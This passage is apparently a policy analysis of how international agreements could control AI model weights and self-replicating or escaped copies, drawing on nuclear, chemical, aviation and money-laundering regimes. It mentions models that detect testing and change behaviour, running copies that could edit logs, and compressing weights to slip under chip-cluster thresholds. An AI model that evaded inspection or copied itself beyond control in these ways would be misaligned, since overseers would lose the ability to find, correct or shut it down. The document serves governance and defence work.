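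The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, added a larger exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty confirmed their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the bomb from spreading further. The exchange remains unequal, since all five still have nuclear weapons. Most countries accept it anyway, partly because inspections reassure them about their neighbours.

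### What an AI bargain could offer

Under an agreement on copying, the United States and China would have to let outsiders check where their companies keep model weights. Most other countries have no frontier developer, so they would mainly give up the freedom to keep a stolen or escaped copy. They would also have to make their cloud providers check customers and act on requests from abroad.

The usual incentive for countries to join is access to advanced chips. Under the proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, only countries whose regulation met international standards could import them. The paper counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list, but only one to three companies at many stages of the AI supply chain. The threat to withhold chips is therefore credible against most countries, but least credible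 against China and the United States.

An unauthorised copy needs chips to run, so handing them out as a reward creates more places where copies could run undetected. Nuclear suppliers face a similar problem, because reactors produce plutonium, and they require safeguards on what they sell. A chip exporter could likewise require registration and inspection for as long as the chips are in use.

Alternatively, the leading countries could keep the weights at home and let others use their models over a programming interface, which would create no copies abroad. But the provider could cut off access in a dispute, and the best open-weight models are only several months behind. A government that can download a model for free and keep it permanently has little reason to admit inspectors in exchange for access to a somewhat better one. Nuclear suppliers never faced this competition because reactors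 can't be copied for free.

A LawAI commentary suggests that, because AI models are easy to copy, the United States could share each new leading model with China and still have full use of it. LawAI offers this as an alternative to a dangerous race and to disarmament, which would mean giving up the technology's benefits. Sharing might make a race less attractive, but it would also give another country a second set of frontier weights. It would be compatible with an agreement on copying only if the recipient registered the weights and protected them as well as the developer did. The company that had paid to train the model would presumably object.

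The most natural reward for joining an agreement on AI self-replication is help when a model escapes. Members could get an early warning and the technical details needed to recognise and remove the copy. A small country with no AI laboratory would struggle to do this alone, and it couldn't download a substitute for that help. The leading AI countries would also benefit, because they need foreign governments to shut down escaped copies of their companies' models.

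### Designs for an agency

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an authority resembling the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. Later that year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes combining an inspection agency with an agreement on chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty. One version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

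| Proposal | Members | Main powers | Effect on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders | Left open | Inspect projects above a threshold, require audits, restrict deployment | Could limit running instances and set security standards for weights |
| Trager and colleagues | Countries seeking certification | Certify national rules on civilian AI | Depends on what each country's law says about copies |
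| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | At first, countries with AI safety institutes | Set standards, monitor companies, later inspect data centres | Protects weights against theft but sets no limit on copies |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | All countries, in principle | Cap computing, license and track chips | Could stop chips from running unapproved models |
| MIRI | A coalition led by the United States and China | Ban large training runs, monitor chips | Covers copies that need more than 16 H100s |

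Certification has an advantage for controlling copying, because national regulators would inspect the data centres and no international official would need to know where the weights are. But a body that certifies a country's laws learns little about whether a particular stolen copy is in that country. The scheme also leaves out military AI, although a military intelligence service is one of the likelier holders of a stolen model.

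*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that an agency monitor companies and sites directly, but only after several earlier stages. National AI safety institutes would first test frontier models, then share their methods, and governments would agree on common standards at summits. The agency would then compare companies' practices with their published promises. Trial visits to data centres would come last, mainly to check that nobody had tampered with monitoring features on the chips.

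The paper assumes that training will stay so expensive that an agency can concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. It concedes that the case for the institutions it proposes would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. Even if training stays expensive, that doesn't help an agency control copying, because running a finished model takes only a tiny fraction of the chips needed to train it.

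The pause button has the same weakness. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite possible limits of 10²⁵ calculations for a training run, or 10²⁰ calculations per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster that fast needs about 100,000 H100s, while the hypothetical trillion-weight model could run on 13. Model locking, one of their hardware measures, would be much more useful. It would restrict which models a chip can run, so nobody could start an escaped copy on a locked chip without approval. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of their hardware measures aren't ready to deploy, and chips already in use would stay unlocked.

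MIRI's draft comes closest to controlling running copies because its limit on chips is so low. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored site. Running the trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight would take a cluster over the limit, but a thief could stay under it by compressing the model to one byte per weight. The treaty would also require far more than a copying rule would. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presents it as a way to pause AI development, which is a lot to accept for a government worried only about escaped models.

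Several articles published in 2026 argue for negotiation. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) urge lawyers to respond to technology companies' own warnings with international regulation. Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is rational for both countries. In the second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) maintain that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This focus on process suits the control of AI copying, because an auditor who can't count hidden copies can still check whether a laboratory logs every transfer of weights.

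Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an initiative to bring governments, AI companies and security experts together before today's decisions limit their options. History suggests that such negotiations tend to settle on whatever is easiest to check. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because checking for them required intrusive inspection. The article's most straightforward proposal for AI is to monitor the computing used for training, since data centres and their power supplies are visible. A treaty limited to that would leave out AI systems copying themselves, which would also require intrusive inspection to check.

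### The argument over the nuclear model

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in 2023 that the nuclear model won't work for AI because inspectors can define, measure and trace uranium and plutonium, but AI has no comparable physical material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that this may be true of a trained model but is certainly not true of training, which requires hugely expensive equipment and energy. The reply is convincing for a limit on training, but it does not answer the objection for a limit on copying, because inspectors would have to find the trained model itself.

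Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at a Russian foreign ministry academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). His reasoning fits open-weight models, but it applies less to closed frontier models, whose developers still decide which machines hold the weights.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in 2025 that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework because AI is a general-purpose technology, and that governments should regulate its uses sector by sector. Dodge and Hochberg also reject the "count-and-cap" approach of arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), an article from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that countries compete in AI through industrial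 capacity, which inspectors can't count the way they count missiles.

These are good objections to a broad limit on AI. They have less force against a rule about where companies keep the weights of a few frontier models, since such a rule wouldn't stop a hospital or a bank from using the models. Nuclear technology has many civilian uses too, and the IAEA handles this by accounting for a few materials. However, a register of copies would be a form of counting and capping, and it would cover only declared copies.

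Dodge and Hochberg also warn that China is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from an agreement that slowed everyone else down. A rule against unauthorised copying largely avoids this problem because it doesn't slow anyone's research. If anything, it favours the leader, whose weights are the most worth stealing. China might therefore see the rule much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as a way of protecting an American lead. It would look fairer if it also required American companies to report their own escaped models and pay for the damage those models cause.

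Afina and Lewis also objected that governments broadly agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons but not about the danger of AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answered that government tests would provide the missing evidence. The break-ins of 2026 have since provided some, though none was a confirmed case of a model copying itself. Boudreaux and colleagues still consider a broad agreement unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean. An agreement limited to escaped copies would require less common ground.

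Some critics say the IAEA has already failed as a model, but according to the paper, most assessments consider it remarkably successful. The agency has a mixed record of dealing with violators and a better record of finding them. However, its inspectors were looking for material that leaves measurable traces, so their success is weak evidence that inspectors could find hidden copies of an AI system.

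*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) raises a difficulty that nuclear inspectors do not face. Recent AI models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so access to a model's weights and training logs may not be enough to oversee it. This is a serious problem for tests of whether a model is inclined to replicate. Checking stored copies is more reliable, because a file that isn't running can't react to an inspector. But inspectors would face the same difficulty if they relied on AI agents to search a site, or on logs that a running model could have edited.

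Hatz defends the nuclear analogy on different grounds, arguing that much of its value doesn't depend on the two technologies being alike. The analogy gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. For example, an agency that knew the limits of material accountancy would spend less on counting files and more on watching the routes out of a data centre.

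Hatz's method probably makes the analogy look more useful than it is. The review included only works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and left out discussions of the analogy that didn't examine a nuclear case closely enough, so writers who think the comparison is a waste of time were less likely to appear among the 43.

### Chemical weapons, aviation and money laundering

The OPCW, which verifies the ban on chemical weapons, faces a problem closer to AI copying than the IAEA does. A factory can make a banned agent from fairly ordinary ingredients, so a complete count of existing stocks doesn't rule out new ones. The organisation lists chemicals by danger and applies the strictest rules to the most dangerous. An agreement on AI copying could sort models in the same way and apply its strictest rules to the strongest unreleased ones. In 2023 the OPCW watched its members destroy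 the last of their declared weapons, but it couldn't confirm the destruction of any they hadn't declared.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, one of the bodies that inspired Trager and colleagues, audits governments' oversight of air safety but has no power to ground an airline. The pressure comes from countries with valuable markets. If a country fails an American safety assessment, for instance, its airlines can't start new services to the United States.

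Aviation's most useful lesson for controlling AI self-replication may be how countries investigate accidents. International rules require an inquiry meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and the results are shared with other countries. Companies and governments would be more willing to report escaped models under similar rules. But an inquiry would need the cooperation of the country where the copy was running, so this approach wouldn't help against a government that wanted to keep the copy.

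The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, may be the best model for controlling AI copies that run on rented machines. Money moves across borders as data, and no inspector can follow all of it, so the task force relies on banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Cloud providers could do the same for people who rent chips. Such a system can also start without a treaty, as the task force did when seven leading economies set it up in 1989. More than 200 countries and territories now follow its standards, and those that do badly go on a public "grey list". Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average.

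Despite controls on money laundering, the UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. A similar success rate against AI copies would be far worse, since a single surviving copy can produce more. Banks have also closed the accounts of charities and customers in poor countries to avoid the cost of checking them, and cloud companies might drop small customers for the same reason. The Financial Action Task Force is also lenient with powerful members. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for tracing who really owns companies, but didn't put it on the grey list.

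An agency overseeing AI copies could combine two of these approaches. Only a few laboratories hold the original weights of frontier models, so inspectors could visit them as the IAEA visits enrichment plants. Rented servers are far too numerous for such visits, so rules like those for banks would suit them better.

### What governments have agreed to

Twenty countries and the European Commission published a call for control of frontier AI on 21 September 2026. The signatories listed on the Finnish president's website include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The call asks companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and it asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. It also proposes an institution that would bring countries together whenever an AI system crossed a capability threshold.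 It doesn't mention copying, self-replication or model weights. Shared incident reports could still cover escaped copies, but only if governments didn't follow the American state laws, which mostly define an incident by the injuries it causes.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), which counted 21 signatory countries a day later. Without the United States and China, the call doesn't bind the governments of the leading AI developers, even politically. The signatories do have some influence through hardware, because ASML, which supplies chipmaking machines, is based in the Netherlands. Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

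On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the council that the risks required government action, not just self-regulation, according to *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026). In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei has also argued for slower progress.

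The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (de Mooij, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had similarly urged governments to see AI as an opportunity and not primarily as something to restrict (Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and contrasts his position with that of Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

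China has been much more willing to discuss an international body. In July 2025 it became the first major power to propose a dedicated AI institution, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. The resulting World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). At the Security Council, China called for shared global governance (The News International, 2026, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*), and *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes China as open to oversight within a UN framework.

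*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that China published a plan in October for UN-centred regulation that also calls for more open-source cooperation with developing countries. That cooperation could increase the number of model copies, and China's support for a UN body doesn't mean that it would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. Many developing countries have had little say in AI governance so far. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. Developing countries' votes would matter in setting up a UN agency, and they have good reason to oppose one that restricted open-weight models without offering something of equal value.

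Mills reports that a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI governance in November by 79 votes to 57. Such a narrow majority is a weak basis for an agency that would need access to private data centres. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis. That could be too late to control self-replication, because a later agreement couldn't recall a model that had already spread. Governments could at least draft the agreement and test its procedures beforehand.

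The most promising development for controlling self-replication was a much smaller step, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents that De Mooij mentions. A promise to report escaped models would fit naturally into such a deal, though even that would take some trust. A study by Ding, reviewed by Hatz, examined American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical contact, which risked exposing sensitive information. A warning about an escaped model would pose a similar risk, since the details that help another country find the copy could also help it steal the next model.
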